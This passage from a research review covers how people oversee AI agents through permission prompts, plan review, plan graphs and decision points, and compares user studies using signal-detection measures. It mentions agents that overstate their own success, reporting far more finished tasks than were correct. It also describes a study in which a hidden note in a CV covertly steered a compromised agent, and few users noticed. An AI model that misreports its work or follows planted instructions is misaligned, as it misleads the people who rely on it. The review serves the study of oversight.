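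A reviewer also has a criterion, usually written c. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which is about AI models that check other models' work, describes it as the amount of evidence an overseer requires before rejecting something. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formula, which is minus half the sum of the two z values that d′ subtracts. For the group that approved everything, c was about 0.7. A reviewer with no leaning either way would score 0, so this group leaned towards approving. They approved overreach far more often than they refused required work.

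The same calculation gives the model-review design a d′ of about 2.0 and a criterion of about 0.9. It blocked less overreach than asking participants to approve every action, but it also blocked fewer required actions. It was therefore more lenient, but it separated overreach from required actions at least as well. This was partly because the model had correctly let eight required actions through. Participants in this group decided three required actions themselves and refused them about 11% of the time.

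In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), twenty volunteers who saw only a short description of each action approved 55.0% of unsafe requests and 91.7% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. Many of the unsafe requests were unsafe because of something the agent had done earlier, which a short description couldn't show.

The d′ of Anthropic's testers can't be calculated, because only the share of bad requests they refused is known. It also depends heavily on the share of good requests they refused.

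| If testers refused this share of harmless prompts | Their d′ would be |
|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0 |
| 3% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 2.0 |

The 3% row uses the refusal rate that Anthropic reports for all permission prompts in ordinary use, which may not apply to these testers. In the top row, the testers were refusing prompts at random, and would need a display they could understand or a reason to look at it. In the bottom row, they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones at least as well as Yan's participants could judge overreach, but refused only when they were nearly certain, so they would need a reason to be stricter.

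The classifier was almost certainly better than the testers at judging clearly dangerous commands like these, although Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused or the classifier blocked in this experiment. Even if the classifier wrongly blocked as many as 5% of harmless commands, the testers could have matched its d′ only by refusing fewer than one harmless prompt in 20,000.

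### Comparing the two populations

Yan's participants refused 59.6% of bad requests, and Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%. These rates don't show that non-technical users are better reviewers than developers, because the two experiments differed in almost everything else.

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants who approved everything |
|---|---|---|
| What they read | A command | A description in plain language |
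| Bad requests | 1 per session | 7 out of 18 |
| Prompts in a session | More than 50 for some testers | 18 |
| Kind of harm | Clearly dangerous | Unrequested and mostly minor |
| Main job | A coding task | Deciding what the assistant may do |
| Bad requests refused | 13.6% | 59.6% |
| Good requests refused | Not reported | 5.9% |

A difference in how often bad requests appear could produce a gap this large without any difference in skill. Someone who has seen forty harmless prompts in a row has good reason to expect another, and will want stronger signs of danger before refusing. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1.8, knows how common bad requests are, and wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible. According to signal detection theory, she should refuse about 74% of bad requests when 7 in 18 requests are bad, but only about 10% when 1 in 50 is bad, because at that rate refusing more requests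 would add more wrong refusals than correct ones.

This example treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is plainly untrue of a command that wipes a database, and nobody told the testers how rare the dangerous command would be. Still, the example shows that the same person could score close to 13.6% in one experiment and above 59.6% in the other. Real permission prompts are much closer to Anthropic's experiment in how rarely a command is dangerous, so Yan's 59.6% is probably too optimistic for everyday use.

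The wording made the task easier for Yan's participants, who could compare "Post publicly that you're going traveling" with what they had asked for without learning any syntax. It also helped that Yan told them their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant", whereas the testers had to produce code and met the prompts along the way. The testers' task should have been easier in one respect, because a clearly dangerous command is wrong in almost any context, while a $25 lounge pass is wrong only if the user doesn't want it.

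The two experiments provide only indirect evidence for the hypothesis that developers mostly fail to look and non-technical users mostly fail to understand. The testers' decline over a session fits an attention problem, but Anthropic didn't measure whether they read the command or what they thought it would do. Yan's participants show that people outside the software industry can judge actions fairly well when the description is plain and they have nothing else to do. But no group in that study saw the same actions written as technical commands, so we can't tell how much the plain wording helped.

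No published study appears to have shown developers and non-technical users the same permission prompts. A direct comparison would show both groups the same actions, sometimes as commands and sometimes in plain language, and keep bad requests equally rare for both.

The closest experiment is in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which 303 people each completed three tasks with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV steered the agent's choice of job candidate. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual. With only a general warning at the start, participants noticed something in 8.6% of cases. An alert that interrupted their work raised this to 25%.

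People with advanced IT or coding skills noticed that something was wrong no more often than the others, whichever warning they saw. Li and colleagues think that experts check the quality of an agent's work but assume it worked honestly. The differences between the groups were small enough to be chance, and the comparison group was also highly educated. The experiment measured whether people noticed a problem, not whether they would have approved it. Subject expertise didn't make people independent of the agent in another experiment either. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 analysts using Claude Code chose the option the agent had been told to favour in 86% of decisions.

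Developers and non-technical users are also becoming harder to tell apart. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, partly to find out whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. Some people who answer prompts in a terminal may therefore be closer to the bakery owner than to a professional developer, so an experiment would have to measure their coding experience directly instead of inferring it from the product they use.

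## Experiments on reviewing plans and drawing them as graphs

Reviewing a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. If the bakery owner had to approve every command, her five-step plan might produce a dozen permission prompts, and she could well stop reading before the one that mattered. She sees the plan while she is still thinking about the job as a whole and her customer list is still intact, so she loses only a minute or two if she changes her mind. The plan also describes the work in terms of customers, prices and emails, which she knows much better than command options like `--in-place`.

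A plan can also reveal when requests that are harmless on their own would cause harm together. The agent might have good reason to read the customer list and to update the bakery's website, but a plan to put the list on the website would publish every customer's address. Many of the unsafe requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were of this kind.

In the expected-value rule, the burden of asking (c) counts once instead of a dozen times, and a wrong refusal (B) does little harm because no work has to stop. So plan review could be worthwhile even if the owner caught a smaller share of bad plans than of bad commands.

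Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, recommend that agents let users review and edit the plan before it runs. They found that users had little control over the plan's quality after their first prompt and often felt trapped once the agent had taken a poor route. They think review matters most when the agent would use up time, credentials or real-world opportunities before anyone could inspect its actions.

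This case assumes that people can tell a sound plan from a flawed one, and that the agent will then carry out the plan properly.

### Can people tell a flawed plan from a sound one?

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, the closest test with ordinary users, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) recruited 347 people through Prolific, all proficient in English and aged 18 to 50. After they excluded people who had failed an attention check and four who had produced unusually many poor plans, 248 remained. They did not screen for software experience, so some participants may have been programmers. Most reported some experience with language models. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and worked in a simulation, so no real money changed hands.

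Each participant used the agent for six everyday tasks, three of which began with a sound plan and three with a flawed one. The plans were numbered lists with up to three levels of detail. The researchers divided participants among four versions of the system:

- **No involvement** (63 people): the agent planned and acted by itself.
- **Execution only** (64 people): the participant checked each action and could accept it, comment on it or choose a different one.
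- **Planning only** (61 people): the participant could add, delete, rewrite or split steps before the agent started.
- **Both** (60 people): the participant could edit the plan and then check each action.

For each plan, the researchers asked participants whether they trusted that carrying it out would give a correct outcome. Participants didn't have to approve or reject any plan, so trust is only a stand-in for approval here. The table gives the results for participants with no involvement.

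| Task | Starting plan | Trusted the plan | Task ended correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change an alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, people trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the sound ones, so their d′ was about 0, meaning they didn't distinguish between the two. The average reported by He and colleagues on their measure of appropriate trust was 0.50, the score a person would get by trusting every plan, since half of them were sound.

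Some of the flaws were hard to see. The currency plan put buying euros and selling dollars into one main step, but the agent performed only one action per main step, so it missed one of the exchanges every time. A tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan still made sense as ordinary English. The scoring is also debatable. The researchers counted the credit card plan as flawed although it usually led to the right result, so they scored trust in it as misplaced even when the outcome was correct. But participants' trust didn't match the actual outcomes much better. It stayed between 79% and 94%, while the share of tasks that ended correctly ranged from 0% to 98%.

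### Taking part in planning

He et al. expected that people who edited plans would become more critical of them. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, but the group's trust was no more appropriate than that of participants who could not edit. The only significant difference was on the alarm task, where those who could edit did worse.

Editing improved the currency plan somewhat, and 10% to 13% of participants who edited it ended up with both exchanges, compared with none of those who didn't. But on average, participants made each of the three sound plans worse. On the alarm task, 95% of results were correct when people weren't involved, compared with 75% when they could only edit the plan. Over all six tasks, editing had no consistent effect on success. It made the work more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating, and left people less confident in the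 plans.

The researchers blame the plans' plausibility. Every plan was neat, logically ordered and covered most of the request. One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The editing tools may also have caused some of the damage. Deleting a step also deleted everything beneath it, and participants asked for an undo button. They deleted steps 394 times and added only 183. The bakery owner might do less harm by describing a change in her own words and letting the agent rewrite the plan.

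For the trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. More careful work on the plan couldn't have prevented that. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, checking each action raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%. In all, 235 of the 717 tasks with a high-quality plan still ended with a wrong result, nearly always because the agent filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action. Current models make far fewer such mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but they also write more polished plans, so flaws may be no easier to spot.

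### Questions before and after the plan

People with experience of the work might make better use of a plan. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a planning mode for Microsoft Excel with 24 people who regularly used spreadsheets and knew formulas. Eight worked in the technology industry. Each person did two similar tasks, such as making a household budget and a personal schedule, one with the planning mode and one without it. In planning mode, the agent could read the workbook but not change it. It asked questions if the request was unclear, then wrote a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps with no technical detail.

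Ten of the 24 participants (42%) changed the first plan they saw. Claude Code users reject a similar share of plans, 39%, though that figure counts plans rather than people. Only two participants edited the plan directly, although 14 praised the ability to do so. Participants were much keener to answer the agent's questions, and responded directly to 88 of the 99. Those answers supplied 44% of everything they told the agent they wanted, while about 8% came after they had seen a plan.

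Participants preferred the planning mode on almost every measure, but the finished workbooks had similar contents with or without it. Kumar and colleagues planted no flaws in the plans, so people may have left the plans unchanged because their earlier answers had already made them good. The researchers compared the workbooks' contents but did not count errors. Their study is better evidence that people will answer questions about a task than that they can check a plan.

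A product can also ask the user questions about the plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* with 214 people doing writing tasks with AI help. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan. Another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third did both, and a fourth saw no questions.

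The question about assumptions reduced overreliance (accepting AI output that shouldn't be accepted) the most, and it didn't make the task more mentally demanding. Asking both questions may have been ineffective or even harmful. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably have picked the less effective one.

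Ghosh and colleagues generated a draft along with each plan, and participants then judged the draft, so the question helped them review existing text. It might work differently when people have to authorise something in advance. It still suits the bakery owner well, because "Remove the duplicates" assumes that two entries with the same name are the same customer, and she knows this is wrong for the café.

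### How a plan graph works

A plan graph shows each step as a box (a node) and each connection between steps as an arrow (an edge). An arrow usually means that one step needs the result of another. In most plan graphs, the arrows never lead back to an earlier box, so the agent can always find an order in which to do the steps. A larger box can contain related boxes, and the user can open a box to see its details.

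The bakery plan has five boxes and four arrows:

```
Find duplicate entries         →  Remove them and save the list
Remove them and save the list  →  Send the email to everyone
Write the price email          →  Send the email to everyone
Send the email to everyone     →  Report how many went out
```

The numbered list put writing the email after cleaning the customer list, as if the email depended on the cleaned list. The graph shows that it doesn't, so the agent could write the email first, and the owner could read it while the agent looked for duplicates. Two arrows meet at "Send the email to everyone", the step where a mistake in either the list or the message would reach her customers. That step is therefore a good place to stop and check both.

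A graph can also show branches. An arrow marked "wholesale" could lead from the customer list to one email, and an arrow marked "everyone else" to another. The product could draw a thick red border around any step that can't be undone. Sending the email would always have one, and saving the list would have one unless the agent had first made a copy. The two steps that deal with duplicates could be grouped in a box called "Clean the list". The owner could open it to see the rule for identifying duplicates and the rows the agent proposed to delete.

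But the graph would contain only what the agent had put into it. If the agent left out wholesale prices, nothing in the drawing would show that the second email was missing. A list could also include some of the same information, because "needs steps 2 and 3" and "can't be undone" both fit on a line of text. With only five steps, the drawing saves the owner little effort. It should help more with longer plans, until there are so many boxes that the graph becomes hard to follow.

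Small studies suggest what users like and dislike about such displays. *CogInstrument* (2026) describes a system that draws a graph of the user's own requirements and reasoning. One participant said the graph exposed contradictions, such as a small budget combined with expensive tastes, that would be hard to isolate in an ordinary chat. *Plover* (2026) describes a system for supervising agents that operate a computer screen. In an early study of six people, one participant found reviewing every step mentally demanding and suggested a preview of the expected outcome instead. Another found the agent's record of its work too technical and disliked words such as "tool". These comments are opinions about using the displays and don't establish that people made better decisions.

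### Two systems built around graphs

Kim, Mitra and colleagues (2025) designed *AIPOM*, a prototype from the company Megagon Labs, for jobs that several specialised agents share. It combines a chat with an editable graph of the plan. Each box in the graph names a task, the agent that will do it, the information it needs and what it will produce. Arrows connect one task's output to another's input. Users can add or delete boxes and arrows, rewrite a task, give it to a different agent or change its inputs and outputs. They can also run a single box, correct its result by hand and continue from there. If a user makes only part of a change, a language model can complete it.

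Kim and colleagues first tested whether the software could repair a broken plan. They took correct plans for mathematics problems, introduced one error into each, and gave the system a written correction or a partial edit to the graph. With GPT-4o, simple edits such as removing a box or adding an arrow always restored the plan, though the edit itself was the repair. Adding a missing box was harder. On one set of problems, a partial edit led to a correct answer 94% of the time, compared with 71% for a detailed written correction. On a more complex set, the figures were 11% and 20%. All the human feedback was simulated, and it already identified the type of error.

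They then ran a pilot study with nine people from an industrial research laboratory. All had postgraduate degrees and had worked with language models. Each person reviewed flawed plans for 12 school-level mathematics problems, four in each of three formats.

| Plan and response | Flawed plans accepted | Correct answer after feedback | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text plan, written comments | 22% | 81% | 174 seconds |
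| Graph, written comments | 11% | 86% | 150 seconds |
| Graph, edits to the graph | 0% | 89% | 155 seconds |

This is direct evidence that graphs help people check plans before the agent acts. Each format received 36 answers, so the percentages correspond to eight, four and no flawed plans accepted. Participants also found the graphs easier to understand and to check for problems.

However, every plan in the pilot was flawed, and the researchers had asked participants for feedback to improve it. Someone who objected to every plan would have accepted no flawed ones, so we can't calculate d′ or know how many sound plans participants would have rejected. The flaws also suited the graph display, because Kim and colleagues created them by adding or removing boxes and arrows, or by changing the agent or the inputs and outputs. One participant remarked that missing arrows were easy to spot. The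 café's two entries are a different sort of problem, because the arrows in the bakery's graph would be correct whether or not the agent merged the entries.

*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) distinguishes a goal, which is a result the user wants, from a task, which is a procedure that might achieve it. "Have a confirmed ticket for under $400" is a goal, while searching for flights and applying a coupon are tasks. For a trip to San Francisco, the system first shows only the main goals (a flight, a hotel and an itinerary). Users can open these to see smaller goals, and edit the goals and their conditions before the work starts. The tasks stay hidden unless the user asks to see them or something goes wrong.

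While the agents work, OrchVis checks their results against the conditions. If the outbound flight clashes with an evening show, it highlights both goals and opens a panel that lists the goals above the tasks and tool calls. The user can compare possible repairs by their predicted progress, risk and cost while unaffected parts of the job continue.

Starting with goals would let the bakery owner use what she knows. She could add "wholesale customers receive wholesale prices" without deciding how the agent should apply those prices. But she would have to trust the software to test that condition properly. OrchVis calculates a score by adding the share of essential conditions met to a weighted share of the optional ones met, so a plan that fails an essential condition can score higher than one that meets them all. If optional conditions had half the weight, a plan that met three of four essential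 conditions and every optional one would score 1.25, while a plan that met all the essential conditions but no optional ones would score 1. OrchVis also reports whether each goal has been achieved, and users would do better to look at that first.

Zhou reports no evaluation of OrchVis and leaves user studies to future work. The OrchVis design is a reasonable proposal for keeping a large plan readable, but nobody has shown that it helps people notice a bad plan.

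### A flowchart compared with two other summaries

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most discouraging evidence about graphs. It compares three ways of summarising the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that can use a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes.

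- The **flowchart** showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The **cited text** explained the answer in a paragraph, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The **specification** listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, with a tick beside each requirement that the agent had apparently met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for instance that a family buying a museum membership didn't want to bring guests.

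Twelve employees of a large technology firm, all with some experience of agents, used each design to check three answers, two of them wrong and one right. The agent's full record was always available beside the summary.

| Design | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
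| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. The flowchart seems to have encouraged this because it focused on the sequence of actions, and a sensible sequence can still include a misread web page. The flowchart did sometimes help, and one participant caught an error by noticing that the agent's process had left out one of the criteria. On average, participants liked the flowchart least of the three summaries.

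People using the cited text caught more wrong answers than people using the flowchart but also doubted more right ones, so the difference between the two designs is less clear than it looks in the first column. With a standard adjustment for the specification's perfect score, d′ is about 0.9 for both the flowchart and the cited text, and about 2.1 for the specification. These values are rough because each design had only 23 verdicts on wrong answers and 12 on right ones. In some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict.

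The specification's lead is uncertain too. Each design had its own tasks, so the flowchart may have had the harder ones. With only two wrong answers per design, a single subtle error could account for much of the gap. People also spent about a third longer with the specification than with the others, and they consulted the full record more often. They may have caught more errors because the design confused them enough to make them look further. The researchers prepared the summaries by hand, and software might prepare them less well. The same team later built an interface around the specification and tested it in a controlled study.

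Even if the ranking is right, we can't infer much from it about plan graphs. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people whether a finished answer was correct, and a reasonable process is weak evidence that it is. A user reviewing a plan before the work starts has to judge whether the process is the one she wants, and a graph of it is much more relevant to that decision. The researchers also never compared the flowchart with an ordinary list of steps, which it would replace in a plan review. Their participants worked for a technology firm, so the results could be better or worse for people who rarely see flowcharts.

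The way people excused errors is harder to dismiss. Participants in the study by He and colleagues also trusted work because it looked sensible, and they were judging plans before the agent acted. They were reading lists, so the problem isn't specific to graphs. A tidy drawing may not solve it, and could make it worse if it makes a plan look more professional than it is.

The specification also contained information that the flowchart lacked. Participants praised its list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. They wanted to know what other routes the agent could have taken and what information it had failed to find. A graph could include all of this, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest putting assumptions into a flowchart. Participants in their studies also wanted to add or change requirements while the agent was planning, which would give them something to correct before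 it acted.

None of these studies gave non-technical users the same plan as a list and as a graph before an agent carried it out. A useful comparison would include both sound and flawed plans, with some flaws that don't affect the arrows. For example, a box labelled "Remove duplicates" looks right whatever the script does with the café's two entries. The owner would have a good chance of noticing the mistake if the step also included the sentence "Entries with the same name count as one customer", whether the plan was a graph or a list.

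## Prototypes that stop for the user's choice

The sentence "Entries with the same name count as one customer" helps prevent a mistake only if the café owner notices it and objects. The agent could instead stop when it finds two entries that might belong together and ask her what to do with them. At a decision point like this, unlike at a permission prompt, the agent offers real alternatives and explains their consequences, and the user can redirect the job without ending it.

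### Two customers, one email address

Suppose that, while cleaning the bakery's list, the agent finds that Anna Reid and Tom Reid have separate entries with the same email address. A permission prompt might read "Merge 2 entries with the same email address?" If the owner says yes, she loses one of the names and perhaps a phone number. If she says no, she can't tell whether the agent will keep both entries, email the Reids twice or abandon the clean-up. A decision point could look like this:

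> Anna Reid and Tom Reid share an email address but have different phone numbers and delivery addresses.
>
> - Keep both entries and send one email addressed to both
> - Keep both entries and send two emails
> - Combine the entries and choose which phone number and delivery address to keep
> - Something else (tell the assistant what you want)
>
> Your list has not changed yet. You can change this answer until the emails go out.

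The owner knows that the Reids are a married couple who order separately, so she can answer immediately. None of the options is harmful in itself, so the unsafe approval rate can't measure how well the screen works. A better measure is how often the result matches what she wanted. She can't answer "yes" by reflex, though after enough of these screens she might start choosing the first option every time. The last option matters because the agent wrote the others and may have misunderstood the problem.

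The promise that she can change her answer holds only if the product delays its changes or can reverse them. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a prototype that labels each action as reversible, compensatable (a later action can make up for it) or irreversible. A merge would be reversible if the product had saved a copy of the list. A sent email would at best be compensatable, since the owner could follow it with a correction. TaskVM also lets the user mark facts that must stay as they are, such as the café's two addresses, and a separate model checks the screen afterwards to see whether they have changed.

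Yang and colleagues had 37 people use both TaskVM and a conversational interface. Participants reported more trust and more control over recovery with TaskVM. Both interfaces replayed recorded runs with the same outcomes, so the extra trust is not evidence that people judged the agent's work more accurately.

### Choices that users never see

Agents often make choices for users without telling them there was a choice. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, gave four blind and low-vision people a browser agent for a week and collected 638 requests. The agent reported finishing 484 tasks, but reviewers judged only 189 correct. In 182 of the others, the user had left something open. Some requests lacked a detail, such as a travel date, and in 75 cases several options fitted equally well. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several at the same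 price without mentioning the other flavours or their ratings. According to the follow-up interviews, in 95% of such situations participants hadn't realised that several options were valid.

A sighted person who leaves an agent to work in the background could miss the same things. The bakery owner would see a tidy customer list and have no reason to suspect that the agent had merged two customers named Reid into one.

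Morae, the agent that Peng and colleagues built in response, looks for these choices at every step:

1. It first carries out any action needed to reveal the options, such as sorting the products by price.
2. It then generates questions about the request and answers them itself. Do several products fit? Is a necessary detail missing?
3. If a choice is open but the agent can't yet describe the options properly, it gathers more information.
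4. Once it can describe them, it pauses and builds a small form for the user to fill in. If no choice is open, it carries on.

An agent that asks before it has searched the shop can't give the user anything to choose between. It could only ask, "Which sparkling water would you like?"

Morae was better than its rivals at pausing at the right moment, but it still made many mistakes. On 128 tasks that needed a pause, it stopped at the correct step 65.6% of the time, compared with 50.8% for Operator, OpenAI's browser agent at the time. On another 128 tasks that needed no pause, Morae succeeded less often than Operator (44.8% against 55.5%). About 40% of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came too early.

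Ten blind and low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the open-source agent that Morae is based on. The nine tasks included buying a highly rated beer and adding an event to a calendar.

| Average per participant | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preference | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Time in seconds | 56 | 87 | 129 |

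All ten preferred Morae, mostly because it asked them to make choices, even though it took about 50% longer than Operator. Peng and colleagues drew these tasks from the same pool as the technical test, half of which they had selected because the user's preference was unclear. This gave an agent built to ask about preferences an advantage it wouldn't have on more routine work. Morae also differed from the other two in its sound cues and its guidance for screen readers, which may explain some of its popularity. The number of matching choices is the most relevant result, and it supports the idea that people get what they want more often when the agent asks them.

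### Changing course during a longer job

Morae's forms deal with one ambiguity at a time. On longer jobs, users also need a way to change the plan after work has begun, and three other prototypes offer different ways to do this.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe Magentic-UI, the system whose records Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used in their comparison of summaries. The agent first asks a question if the request is unclear, then drafts a plan. The user can edit the steps directly or describe a change in the chat, and the agent doesn't start work until she accepts the plan. During the work, she can pause the agent and take over its browser, for example to pick a different seat on a shuttle bus, and then hand the browser back. The agent also stops for approval before actions it can't undo.

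Twelve people, all with some experience of agents, used Magentic-UI for an hour. They supervised three jobs at once, including ordering a pizza. The study did not compare Magentic-UI with another system. Participants gave it an average score of 74.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only five of the twelve said they would like to use it frequently.

Participants often edited the plan before it ran, usually to add a personal preference, and many said that the agent followed plans faithfully. It was less reliable when they changed something midway, and one participant complained that it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four participants wanted a third option besides yes and no when the agent asked for approval.

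Cocoa (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), designed for scientists working in a shared document, lets the user decide in advance where the agent will stop. The agent waits when it reaches a step that the user has assigned to herself. For instance, she might let it search for papers but choose the most important ones herself before it continues. She can also correct the result of any step, and if she changes a step substantially, the agent suggests new versions of the later steps.

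Sixteen researchers, mostly doctoral students in computer science or related fields, tried Cocoa on a question from their own work. They also did a similar task using an ordinary chat window with the same agent.

| Median rating out of 5 | Chat | Cocoa | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to steer | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Easy to use | 4.5 | 4 | No |
| Generally useful | 3.5 | 3.5 | No |

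Participants felt better able to direct the agent but didn't find its results more useful. The chat window had no editable plan, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from assigning steps and how much from having a plan to edit.

In the laboratory, most participants gave every step to the agent, out of curiosity or because time was short. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, particularly strategic decisions and close reading. People may need to learn what an agent does well before they can decide where it should stop. The bakery owner might give the agent the whole job the first time and keep the email for herself the second time.

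*Plover* focuses on repairing a plan that has started to go wrong. The user reviews a draft plan, which is locked once she approves it and the agent starts. If she then types a correction or draws on a screenshot to mark the right button, the software shows a proposed revision next to the current plan, with the differences summarised, and she decides whether to adopt it. Only unfinished steps can change. If the owner remembered the wholesale prices after the agent had cleaned the list, the proposal would change the steps for writing and sending the emails but not the clean-up. It wouldn't reverse even a bad clean-up, because the software keeps completed steps as a record.

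The evaluation of these controls began with 38 computer tasks that another agent had failed. Working alone, Plover's agent fell short on 26 of them. The paper's first author then repeated those 26, correcting the agent about twice per task on average as it worked. This time, 17 ended in complete success, 6 in partial success and 3 in failure. *Plover* presents the result as an upper bound because an expert who knew the system made the corrections. Some of the 26 might also have gone better on a second attempt without help. The evaluation shows that a person can correct many failing tasks with a sentence or a mark on the screen, but not that ordinary users would notice in time that a task needed correcting.

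### A schedule for checking

If users can't be relied on to notice problems, the agent has to decide when to ask them to check its work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat this as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise agents. Seven disliked being asked to confirm only at the end. When the result was wrong, participants usually checked the steps in order from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They told the agent how to fix it, then waited while it redid the work from there. Checking every step would avoid the long search, but one participant said that in that case "I'd rather do it myself".

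The model turns this pattern into an estimate of time. For each step it needs the chance that the agent gets the step right and four durations:

- **Confirm:** how long the user takes to check the state of the work at a stop.
- **Diagnose:** how long she takes to inspect one earlier step while looking for the mistake.
- **Correct:** how long she takes to explain the mistake to the agent.
- **Redo:** how long the agent takes to repeat a step.

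Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and the next stop comes after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the job is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. In the brackets, "diagnose" is the time to inspect steps i + 1 to m, and "redo" is the time to repeat steps m to j. V(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end if every later stop is in the best place. After an error at step m, the user knows that everything up to step m − 1 is right, so the calculation resumes from there. The algorithm starts with the last step and works backwards because each step's value depends on the values of later steps.

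Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with five steps that the agent gets right 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time. Confirming, inspecting and redoing each take one unit of time. The example excludes the time spent explaining corrections, because every mistake needs fixing whatever the schedule. The best schedule is to stop after step 2 and again after step 5. If the user finds at the first stop that step 2 was wrong, they correct it and the next stop comes after step 3.

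The equation gives these average costs for the example:

| Schedule | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Check only at the end | 9.7 minutes |
| Check after every step | 9.0 minutes |
| Best schedule | 7.5 minutes |

The early stop is worthwhile because the first two steps are the least reliable. There is a 51% chance that at least one of them is wrong, and an undetected mistake would spoil the three steps that follow. After that, the agent is reliable enough that another stop before the end would not be worthwhile.

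Zhou and colleagues compared intermediate stops placed by the model with a single check at the end. Their 48 participants did both in three simulated settings: an online shopping cart, an image editor and a cooking game. The mistakes came from real agent failures, such as not replacing an out-of-stock item. Participants finished 13.5% faster on average with the intermediate stops, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The experiment is good evidence for checking midway, but it didn't include evenly spaced stops, so it doesn't show that people need an algorithm to choose where the stops go.

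The model also assumes that a user who checks the work will recognise a mistake. The eight participants in the earlier sessions failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 attempts. The participants in He and colleagues' experiment did much worse with plans that looked reasonable. If the owner misses a mistake at a stop, the schedule counts all the work up to that point as correct, and she may never look at it again.

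An even bigger limitation for the bakery is that the model counts only lost time. It treats an email with the wrong prices as a step to repeat, even though 400 customers have already read it. A product would need a separate rule that stops the agent before any irreversible step, however reliable that step is.

The model also applies only to work that is clearly right or wrong. In the early sessions, one agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and participants struggled to say whether this was a mistake. The agent should have offered them the choice. A schedule based on error rates won't find such choices, because the agent can carry out every step correctly and still choose something the user wouldn't have wanted.

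### Who decides that it is time to stop

In the prototypes, different parts of the system make this decision, and sometimes the user does. The last two columns show their methods applied to the bakery.

| Who decides | Example | What it would probably catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | Magentic-UI always asks before uploading a file | Sending the emails | The Reids' shared address |
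| A separate model | Magentic-UI has a second model judge whether a click needs approval | A click that would delete the list | A preference that the owner never stated |
| The agent itself | Morae questions itself about open choices | The Reids' shared address | A choice that it wrongly considers settled |
| The user, in advance | Cocoa waits at steps that she has assigned to herself | A badly worded email | A problem that she didn't foresee |

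Magentic-UI combines the first two. Its developers labelled every type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent asks before taking any action in the first group, but scrolls pages and does other harmless things without asking. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible because it might open a menu or buy a car, so the second model looks at the particular case. This takes less computation than having a model examine every action, and the agent's arguments can't override the fixed labels. But a rule about types of action doesn't account for what a particular customer would prefer.

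The agent is best placed to notice an ambiguity because only it has both the details of the request and the partly finished work in front of it. Developers influence its judgement mainly through written instructions. In Magentic-UI, Mozannar and colleagues use a short description to instruct the agent that it can ask the user to clarify the task, or to help when it is stuck, but should first do its best without her. They wanted as few interruptions as possible and settled on this wording by trying the system informally. They explain that they could not test it against a record of the right moments to ask because they had none.

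The agent seems to have followed the instruction almost too closely. In an automated test with 162 difficult questions, a language model played a user who had seen a human-written method for each one. The simulated user's help raised the share of correct answers from 30.3% to 51.9%. The agent asked for help during the work in only 10% of tasks, even though it still got nearly half the questions wrong. The simulated user also improved the score by commenting on plans and by answering when the agent gave up. Five of the twelve human participants wanted more clarifying questions when a request was vague.

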